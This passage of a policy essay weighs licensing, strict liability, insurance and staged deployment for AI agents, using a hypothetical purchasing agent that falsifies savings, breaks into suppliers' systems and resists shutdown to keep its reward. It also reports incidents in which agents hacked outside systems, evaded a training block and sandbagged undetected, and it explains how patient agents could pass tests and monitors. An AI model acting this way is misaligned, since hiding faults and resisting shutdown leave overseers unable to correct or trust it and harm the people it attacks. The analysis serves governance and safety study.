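The interviewees mostly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run already cost billions of dollars. Another said AI companies were not seeking such barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That explanation is weaker now, since by 2026 lawmakers could write rules for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The third, the former staffer, said large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law. This would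 force competitors to adopt the same practices, while the large companies would avoid new costs.

Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded people who worked for companies that develop general-purpose AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing rules on such systems, so the interviews are weak evidence of how licensing officials would behave.

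More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that AI companies' influence threatens the rule of law. Their examples, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, include retaliation against whistleblowers, large political donations, and officials who own shares in companies they regulate.

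In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. The classic theory suggests that it wanted protection from smaller rivals, but its statement is also consistent with worry about its own agents after the attack on Hugging Face, and the company may have had that motive too. Trump, responding to a wider call by AI executives to slow down, asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Hawley had his own suspicions, though he drew a different conclusion. At a Senate hearing the day after the accord, he rejected proposals to let AI companies help write the rules and to exempt them from antitrust law so that they could cooperate, MeriTalk reported. He wanted the companies to be liable for hacking by their agents instead.

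The accord is closer to what Wei's interviewees feared than to Stigler's theory. It lets companies choose their auditors and write their standards, and it creates no costly barrier for competitors. But it is not clear evidence of capture. Trump opposed binding rules anyway, so the companies may not have caused the outcome.

Chip exports provide a better test, because the US government already licenses them. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but neither company had sent any of them. Nvidia later said it had stopped supplying the H200 to China. According to a New York Times investigation, some of the approved buyers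 had ties to suppliers of China's military. People can disagree about whether the approvals harmed the public, but the case shows that a company can lobby for easier approval while the licence requirement stays in place.

### Replies and remedies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It argues that the greater threat comes from other groups whose income AI may reduce, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. These groups could press a central regulator to refuse licences for safe systems. For example, an association of professional buyers would have an obvious reason to oppose the purchasing agent, and could present its opposition as concern about safety.

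This warning is fair, but it does not show that AI companies are harmless. A regulator could be too lenient with large developers and too strict with products that threaten a well-organised profession.

To counter regulatory capture, Wei and colleagues suggest that governments hire more technical experts, enforce limits on the jobs staff can take after leaving government, and give non-industry groups access before officials draft a law. They also suggest independent funding, which could make auditors and researchers less dependent on the companies they study. Their interviewees supported transparency about lobbying, but most doubted that it would be enough.

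Expertise deserves priority because a regulator that can run its own examinations has less need to trust the applicant. The House draft would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years. But funding can't provide a test that nobody has invented, and until one exists, even an honest and expert examiner would have to rely on judgement for many decisions, which leaves more room for influence.

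### Are bans, courts and testing bodies less exposed?

A ban gives officials fewer decisions to make than licensing does. Once the law forbids a class of system, a developer gains nothing by persuading an examiner that its own system is safe. Companies would instead try to influence how the law defines that class. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by pushing for higher compute thresholds and a wider exemption for open-source models. A compute threshold would also need regular cuts as training becomes more efficient, and companies could lobby against each one. They could also lobby over Cohen's plan to relax the ban when researchers can verify an agent's safety, because somebody has to decide when that has happened.

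Courts are harder than regulators to influence through a long working relationship. A judge usually hears one case and moves on, and the injured party's lawyer challenges the company's account. Companies could still withhold records that a victim needs, or ask the legislature to limit damages. Wei and colleagues include courts among the institutions that industry may try to influence.

Private testing bodies look the most exposed to capture. They need access to models and often depend on developers for income, so a developer may be able to replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. Even METR, which has published critical findings, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under terms that let OpenAI block conclusions based on confidential information. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to have a government licence, but this would reduce the weakness only if the officials who license the auditors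 were independent.

### The purchasing agent applies for a licence

The purchasing agent's developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold, so it must apply for a license before it starts. In its safety case, the developer claims that the agent will have no access to the accounts that control its off switch. The authority reviews the design, hires hackers to attack a copy of the system that contains a weaker agent, and is satisfied.

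The developer also claims that the agent would not use those accounts if it found a way in. Its evidence is 200 tests in which an earlier, smaller version left a dummy account alone. The examiner asks how often that version recognised that the account was a dummy, and whether the larger version will behave the same way. The developer doesn't know, so under a strict standard of proof the authority has to refuse.

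It might instead license a different agent, requiring the developer to total the reward over six months rather than twelve. That agent would turn down the cheaper pump supplier, and the manufacturer would miss the saving. A one-week limit would remove much more of the incentive to seize control, but also most of the agent's value as a planner. An inspector could check either limit in the training code without relying on the agent's behaviour, although the trained agent might still plan further ahead than the limit.

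The authority could also cap any single commitment at $50,000. The agent would then have to ask a human buyer before it spent $60,000 on approving the supplier. Suppose that when the licence comes up for renewal, the developer says the cap has cost its customers millions and asks the authority to raise it to $500,000. Only the developer has the sales data, and the person presenting it used to work for the authority. The agent's clean record over the previous year seems to support the request, but an agent that was waiting for more freedom would have produced the same record.

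Suppose the authority grants the request, and in August an auditor finds falsified savings. The authority withdraws the licence and orders the developer to shut the agent down. The order works only if people can still switch the agent off. Shutdown would deprive the agent of its reward from September to December, a loss that Cohen expects a capable planner to prevent.

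## Strict liability for the harm agents do

A licensing authority would judge the purchasing agent's precautions in advance. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the precautions and pays for any harm they fail to prevent. This works well for moderate harm that a court can trace to the agent, but not when the damages exceed the developer's assets. Cohen and colleagues fear harm on that scale.

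### How a claim runs

Suppose the purchasing agent breaks into a pump supplier's computers, reads its price list and uses it to negotiate a discount. If the supplier sues, it must show a loss that the law recognises, such as the money it gave up in the discount. It must also show that the agent caused the loss, which it can't do if it would have cut its prices anyway. The defendant must be somebody who is legally responsible for the agent. The supplier must also prove the amount of the loss, because damages are normally meant to put the victim in the position it would have been in without the harm.

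An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it can be difficult to decide whom to sue instead. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists four possible defendants: the developer of the model, the vendor that packaged it as a product, the business that gave the agent credentials and a task, and the employee who started it.

Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, the supplier would also have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes only this requirement. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that a strictly liable developer could still object that the victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

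Proving carelessness can be very hard. The supplier would need to know how the developer trained the agent, which precautions it considered and why it rejected some of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls this an impossible burden, because the evidence is in a few companies' laboratories. "Impossible" is too strong, since a court can order a company to hand over documents, but a small supplier may not be able to afford experts to interpret them.

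### Why paying for harm encourages precautions

Say a break-in would cost its victims $2 million, and an unprotected purchasing agent has a 5% chance of causing one each year. The developer could add a filter that limits which computers the agent can reach. It could also pay a person to review the agent's network activity.

| Precautions | Yearly cost | Chance of a break-in | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
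| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 5% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Filter | $20,000 | 2% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Filter and reviewer | $70,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $90,000 |

A strictly liable developer expects to pay the amount in the last column, so it buys the filter and does without the reviewer. This is also the cheapest choice for society. A developer that pays for all harm will keep adding precautions as long as each one prevents more harm than it costs.

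Negligence can lead to the same choice, because a well-informed court would call the developer careless for leaving out the filter but not for leaving out the reviewer. However, under negligence, a careful developer's victims bear the remaining $40,000, whereas under strict liability the developer does. If the agent creates $50,000 of value a year, a developer facing only negligence makes $30,000 after buying the filter and keeps selling, even though the agent costs society $60,000. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10,000 and take the agent off the market. Strict liability therefore affects how much of a risky activity people undertake as well as how carefully they do it.

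Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to judge the design, which is useful if the best precaution is a training method that nobody outside the company has heard of. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill on product liability for AI, make a similar point in a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. They say the bill prescribes no particular precautions but gives developers a reason to find their own.

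These results hold only if everyone is rational, fully informed and uninsured, and the courts work properly (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). A developer of planning agents is not fully informed. If the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the developer can't estimate how likely it is to cause harm. Strict liability would make the developer more willing to pay for research into the agent's real tendencies, but the research may not succeed.

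### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A company is judgment-proof to the extent that it cannot pay the damages it owes. If it has assets A and faces a yearly probability p of causing harm H, then

expected harm = p × H

expected liability = p × (H or A, whichever is smaller)

A developer with $50 billion in assets might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $50 million a year. A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year but expected liability by only $25 million, so the developer would decline it.

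Neither stricter rules about fault nor larger awards help here. If the possible harm were $2 trillion, the developer would still expect to pay $50 million.

Competition may make this worse. Trout's 2024 paper describes a winner's curse, in which the developers that most underestimate the risks are likely to be the most successful. Suppose three companies, each with $50 billion to lose, put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They would expect to pay $500 million, $50 million and $5 million a year, respectively. The most optimistic company will probably spend the least on safety and release its agent first, whether or not its estimate is right.

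### Extra damages for warning accidents

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed a way around this problem in 2024. He suggested that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it was still able to pay. Trout credits Weil with the only earlier study of AI liability that dealt with existential risk.

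In the example, the developer's expected liability falls $950 million short of the expected harm. If it has a 10% chance each year of a warning accident, the extra damages for each one should be

$950 million / 0.10 = $9.5 billion

The developer can afford that. It now expects to pay $50 million for catastrophes and $950 million for warning accidents, or $1 billion in total. If the $200 million precaution halves the chance of both, it cuts the expected payments by $500 million a year, so the developer buys it.

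The method works only if warning accidents are fairly common. If the chance of one is 1% a year, the extra damages would have to be $95 billion, which the developer doesn't have. The lowest workable chance is $950 million / $50 billion, or 1.9% a year.

A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If it put the chance at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would fall from $9.5 billion to $950 million, and experts on AI disagree by more than a factor of ten. American courts would also face a constitutional limit, since the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If a warning accident did $10 million of damage, a $9.5 billion award would be 950 times the compensation. A legislature might avoid part of this difficulty by setting a fine instead.

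For planning agents, the biggest problem with Weil's proposal is that it works only if the precautions that reduce warning accidents also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A developer could prevent warning accidents by training its agent not to attack outside computers in situations that resemble past incidents. That would cut its punitive damages but might leave the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. An agent that waits for a good opportunity to take control may cause no warning accidents, so its developer would never pay punitive damages. The proposal is much better suited to reckless agents, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, than to patient ones.

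Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide accidents, so the proposal would need a duty to report them.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

A legislature could instead require developers to carry liability insurance for more than their assets are worth. Trout (2024) takes this idea from nuclear power and proposes that developers of the most capable models bear strict, exclusive and capped liability for events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have.

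Exclusive liability means victims can claim only from the developer, even if somebody else was partly to blame. An insurer then has one policyholder to inspect, and the parties avoid years of litigation over how to divide the blame. But customers have less reason to be careful. Trout accepts that customers can help prevent harm, but cites research that their role shrinks as agents become more autonomous and developers know more than customers do.

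The cap limits the total that victims can recover, though bankruptcy already limits what they can collect. Trout would set the cap well above the developer's assets and make the developer insure the whole amount. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion, his example figure, would make developers any more careful.

In the example of the $200 million precaution, an insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay would price $200 billion of cover against a 1/1,000 annual risk at 1/1,000 × $200 billion = $200 million a year. Halving the risk would cut the premium by $100 million.

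| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution | Does it spend the $200 million? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability alone | $25 million | No |
| $9.5 billion for each warning accident, and the precaution halves those too | $500 million | Yes |
| The same, but the precaution prevents only catastrophes | $25 million | No |
| $200 billion of insurance, with a premium that follows the risk | $100 million | No |
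| $500 billion of insurance, with a premium that follows the risk | $250 million | Yes |
| $200 billion of insurance, with a fixed premium | $0 | No |

Insurance for $200 billion quadruples the incentive, but this precaution is worthwhile only if the cover exceeds $400 billion. Trout's example of a cap is therefore too low if some expensive precautions work, though it may be reasonable if none do.

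A developer that pays a fixed premium has less reason to be careful than one with no insurance, because the insurer pays for the catastrophe and charges the same however careful the developer is. Economists call this moral hazard. To prevent it, the insurer has to find out which precautions work and reward developers for taking them. Like a licensing official, an insurer of planning agents couldn't rely on test results, but it could base the premium on things it can inspect, such as the length of the planning period in the training code.

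Nuclear insurers lack long records of accidents, so they model how an accident could develop and send specialised engineers to inspect plants. Trout also describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. Every company in one nuclear insurance mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, belongs to the institute. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Insurers and industry bodies can therefore influence dangerous businesses, but nobody can yet model a capable AI planner the way engineers model a reactor.

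### When insurance works as regulation

In a 2025 analysis, Trout asks when insurance in general reduces harm despite moral hazard. He first considers why an uninsured company might make distorted decisions. It may be unable to pay for the harm, expect a government bailout, be too optimistic or be racing its competitors. The more such distortions there are, the more an insurer could help. He then asks whether the insurer has the means and the motive to do so. It can inspect the company, refuse cover, charge less for better precautions, make the company pay part of each loss, fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules.

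Regulation by insurance has a mixed record. Supporters cite insurers that enforced safety codes and spread good practice. Critics cite insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information.

Trout finds the greatest potential in catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer. A manufacturer whose purchasing agent keeps stopping the production line will switch to another vendor, so vendors already have a commercial reason to prevent that fault. They have much less commercial reason to prevent an agent from robbing suppliers to benefit its customer.

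He concludes that the AI industry has many of the distortions that insurance could correct, but that a suitable insurance market is unlikely to develop by itself. He rejects a broad duty to buy any policy in favour of a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks at a few large developers and encourages them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. The requirement would forbid developers to insure themselves through a subsidiary, since that would leave the risk with the same owners.

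In a mutual, each developer helps pay for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to watch the other developers. Members would need to share their safety problems, which might be politically awkward because Senator Hawley opposes an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the idea, although he says his employer did not fund the research.

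### After an irreversible catastrophe

All these repairs depend on payments made before the worst harms occur. If an agent causes human extinction, nobody is left to sue or be compensated. If it takes lasting control of banks, communications and power stations, a court can still order the developer, or an insurer that promised $200 billion, to pay, but nobody may be able to enforce the order.

Only money due in advance, such as a premium or punitive damages for a warning accident, can influence the developer. Trout expects governments to back risks that private insurers can't carry. A government could charge the developer a yearly fee equal to the expected harm, but for extinction the fee is very sensitive to the estimate of risk. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people come to $80,000 trillion. If the yearly chance of extinction were one in a million, the fee would be $80 billion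 a year, which is more than the developer owns, so it would work as a ban. At one in a billion, the fee would be $80 million, which the developer could easily pay. No available test can determine which estimate of the risk is right.

### American law in late 2026

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making AI creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

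Existing law has a large gap, however. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets a victim who loses at least $5,000 sue someone who intentionally accessed a computer without permission. An agent may break into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish its task, though no person intended it to. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody would be liable.

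Victims can still sue for negligence, and saying that the software acted by itself is a weak defence for a company. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal briefings site, California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used the AI from raising this defence. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the law does not create strict liability.

In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley's slogan was "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, but the bill requires fault, so it would not impose strict liability. MeriTalk reports that the bill would apply the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. It would also make developers liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew,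 or had reason to know, that their agent could hack.

This requirement matters most when an agent hides what it can do, because the developer could produce a long record of passed tests and say it had no reason to expect a break-in. The bill has one advantage over damages because, according to Murphy, it would threaten the heads of AI companies with prison, a penalty that does not depend on how much money the company has.

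At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to make developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, comes closer to strict liability. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue them.

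Other proposals impose strict liability but cover only some victims. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers took all reasonable care, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The pump supplier is not a user, so the bill would not help it. The Institute for Law & AI would apply strict liability to attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from weapons of mass destruction. It notes that victims will get nothing if they can sue only the attackers, who may be small and have little money.

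The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states. It would make developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP strictly liable if a model

- kills at least 100 people;
- seriously injures at least 500;
- significantly disrupts critical infrastructure;
- or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.

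Every such developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole sum, so victims could collect from the richest. That would reduce the judgment-proof problem but not solve it. The bill does not require insurance, even though its findings describe harm too large for any victim or customer to absorb or insure against. If two developers with $50 billion each caused $1 trillion of harm, their victims could collect at most a tenth of it.

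### Contracts that move the cost

A strictly liable developer can still try to make someone else pay for the harm. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

In theory, moving liability to the customer need not weaken the developer's incentive to be careful. A customer that has to pay for the agent's break-ins will offer less for a dangerous agent, so the developer still gains by making it safer. But this works only if the customer knows how dangerous the agent is. A manufacturer that buys the agent can't examine the training code, and it knows even less than the developer about how the agent would behave outside a test. The manufacturer may also be too small to pay for the harm. If the developer has $50 billion and the manufacturer has $200 million, moving the liability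 cuts the most a victim could recover to 0.4% of the original amount.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void any contract that requires others to reimburse a developer for its liability under the bill. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would refuse to enforce terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act lets a business that only uses an AI product ask to leave a lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

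### European law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation but would not have imposed strict liability. The Commission has since withdrawn it. The incidents of 2026 revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament now see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has said the existing AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

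The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can presume a defect in some cases, for example if the company refuses to disclose evidence.

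The directive leaves three important gaps for planning agents. Only natural persons can claim, so a supplier that trades as a company can't use it. It doesn't cover harm that an agent does in the developer's own tests, because the agent is not yet on the market. And a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. A developer whose agent recognised and passed every available test would have a good chance of succeeding with this defence.

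### The Medicare portal incident

In the Medicare portal incident, agents targeted an Australian government website that contained health information. Dickinson Wright lists it with several other cases from 2026, including more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. A claim for damages over such an incident could fail even under strict liability.

The victim would first have to show whose agents caused the harm. A website's logs record requests and network addresses, but not which model made the requests, and an agent can work through somebody else's server or account. When hundreds of malicious packages flooded RubyGems, a software registry, in May, independent researchers linked them to OpenAI's agents. Their evidence included the letters "oai" in package names and code that looked machine-written, both of which someone else could imitate. The developer's own records would be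 the best evidence, but a victim may not know which developer to ask. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activity, but a victim that hears nothing from the developer may never learn that it has a claim.

The harm is also hard to price. If an agent copies a patient's record, the patient has lost some privacy but perhaps no money. If a court values the loss at $50 for each of 100,000 patients, the total is $5 million, but few would sue alone for $50, so the patients need a way to sue together. If the site blocks the agent, the site's owner may have lost only a few days of staff time. The damages would be tiny, even if the attempt showed that the agent would try to break into a health service.

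Courts can issue orders as well as award damages. Florida's attorney general has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Such an order would impose part of a licensing system through a lawsuit, but a judge would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail.

### A claim over the purchasing agent

Suppose the pump supplier loses $36,000 because the agent used the stolen price list to negotiate a discount, and spends another $14,000 securing its computers. Under strict liability, the supplier avoids an expensive argument about how the developer trained the agent. But the supplier would still have to prove the break-in and explain why it would not have cut its prices anyway. If that costs $60,000 in legal fees, the supplier won't sue for $50,000, and the developer pays nothing.

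The developer also avoids paying for break-ins that nobody notices. If victims discover one in five and always sue, it pays for a fifth of the harm. Awarding five times the loss would correct this if the court knew the discovery rate. But that rate may depend on the agent. One that plans a year ahead has a good reason to hide a break-in, since a manager who finds it may switch the agent off.

If the agent resists being shut down, as in the licensing example, a damages award won't stop it. The developer would have to pay for the harm the agent did while it stayed in control, up to the $50 billion the developer owns.

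Compulsory insurance could influence a developer before its agent causes any harm. For example, an insurer might examine the training code and offer to cover the agent for $2 million a year if its reward covers a week, or $40 million if it covers twelve months. The developer expects the longer period to bring in only an extra $30 million, so it chooses the week. The insurer has no test that shows what either agent would do, so its prices reflect its judgement that a longer planning period is more dangerous. If it refused to cover the twelve-month agent at any price, the developer could not legally sell it, and a private company would have made the decision that a licensing authority would make under licensing.

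## Staged deployment and mandatory testing

Licensing officials and insurers have to judge the purchasing agent before it has done any real work, whereas staged deployment lets the developer watch it deal with real suppliers and gradually larger sums of money. The agent then has real opportunities to misbehave, rather than simulated ones it might recognise as tests. But good behaviour with an early $500 order is weak evidence of what the agent will do with a year's budget.

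### How a staged release works

In a staged release, the developer usually tests the model, lets some employees use it, offers it to a few outside customers and then sells it to everyone. Before each step, someone compares the model's record so far with a standard and decides whether to widen the release, hold it or withdraw the model. Under mandatory testing, the law requires the tests. At present, companies mostly choose both the tests and the pass mark.

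Some thresholds concern what a model can do and determine which precautions it needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, works this way. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI explains, if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems;
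- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

OpenAI then requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Other thresholds concern behaviour, such as a limit of one unauthorised purchase in 10,000 orders.

Once a model is in use, its developer has to notice when it misbehaves. OpenAI runs automated classifiers on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions, and these classifiers can stop a task. Inside the company, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

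People may still react slowly to an alarm. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model got around a block on internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

### What a clean record proves

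Suppose that an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million runs. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs 3 million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million runs with one failure.

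In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged no action by Astra as part of a broader harmful plan. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions is therefore about 3/54,218, or 55 per million tasks. If Astra handled 10 million similar tasks a week, the simulation couldn't rule out such an action in as many as 550 of them, though the true number may well be zero.

The bound also assumes that the monitor notices every failure. If it notices only a fraction d, the bound rises to

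p ≈ 3/(n × d)

so a monitor that catches half of all failures doubles the limit to 0.2% for 3,000 runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. For failures that an agent actively hides, nobody knows d, and a clean record may set no useful limit at all.

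Repeated runs may not be independent either. If a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the results provide closer to the evidence of 30 independent runs than 3,000. The limit is then about 10%.

Even a large, independent sample covers only the conditions tested. OpenAI reports that in Apollo Research's simulated project on AI welfare, Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm false labels would do. The upper bound on the rate for those runs is 0.015%. Without that explanation, Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs, about 11 times the bound. A regulator who had seen only the first set of runs would have badly underestimated the risk under the other prompt.

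### When the agent has more to gain

Each stage of a long-term planner's release gives the agent more power, which is the change in conditions that matters most. In the earlier example, the purchasing agent earned 12 units of reward if it took control of its off switch, nothing if it tried and failed, and 9 if it behaved. Suppose that every opportunity is real, and let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected reward for trying is 12 × s, which exceeds the reward for behaving only when s is above 75%.

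| Stage | Chance of success | Value of trying | Value of behaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts orders for a buyer to sign | 0% | 0 | 9 |
| Places small orders alone | 5% | 0.6 | 9 |
| Runs one plant for a month | 40% | 4.8 | 9 |
| Runs all purchasing for a year | 80% | 9.6 | 9 |

The agent behaves perfectly in the first three stages, however often the developer repeats them, and takes control in the fourth. The 3/n bound holds only for the stages that produced the record, so it can't be used to estimate the risk in the next one. The agent can behave this way without recognising a test or even knowing that the release has stages. If it does know, it has another reason to behave well in the early stages, because a clean record leads to the fourth.

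Smaller steps would help somewhat. If the developer raised the agent's chance of success by one percentage point at a time, the agent would make its attempt at 76%, and people would have a 24% chance of stopping it. If the agent had less to lose, with good behaviour worth only 3 units, it would try as soon as its chance passed 25%, when it would still probably fail. Staging therefore works best against impatient agents. The agents that broke into outside computers in 2026 did so during tests and training, long before anyone had given them a year of freedom, so current systems may well reveal many of their faults early. Cohen is concerned about later systems that would lose little by waiting.

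### Short runs and long runs

Clean short runs say surprisingly little about long ones, even if the agent is no more dangerous on its 200th day than on its first. After 3,000 clean one-day runs, the limit on the failure rate is 0.1% a day. Over 250 working days, that allows a failure in

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

of year-long runs. To bring the yearly figure below 1%, the developer would need about 75,000 clean days, or 300 agents working for a year.

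The assumption that every day is alike is also wrong for a planner. In a thousand six-month trials, the purchasing agent would stay with the old pump supplier every time, but it would switch as soon as it had a twelve-month contract, because switching takes nine months to pay off. It might also wait for the longer contract before acquiring a spare administrator account. Osogami's rule, which allows one more unsupervised action once shorter sequences have proved very safe, fails if the extra time makes such an investment worthwhile.

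Short tests can also miss what a model can do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to breach. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A test with a five-hour limit would have recorded 12 failures. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have missed at least half of its successes.

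Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution about the results. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results also don't show whether a model would attack a real company. But a regulator that relied on five-hour tests would have placed GPT-6.2 Astra in too low a category and required too few precautions.

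### The Astra releases

OpenAI held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns. The model had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before giving more employees access to it as a coding agent, and paused any work that did not meet the new safeguards.

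OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations first, with paying subscribers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI seems to have enforced its internal stages, because it stopped work that failed to meet the conditions. The external stages seem closer to a fixed schedule, because OpenAI announced the wider release on the same day as the limited one, and a few days could not reveal how an agent behaves over months. Reserving the cybersecurity functions for trusted testers protects against criminals, but much less against an agent that misbehaves on its own.

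AISI tested Astra before its release and found that, in simulations, it attacked external software projects more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released the model with a summary of these findings, relying on safeguards that AISI had not included in its tests. The decision may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had designed those safeguards to block such attacks, but OpenAI alone made it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI also cautioned that finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

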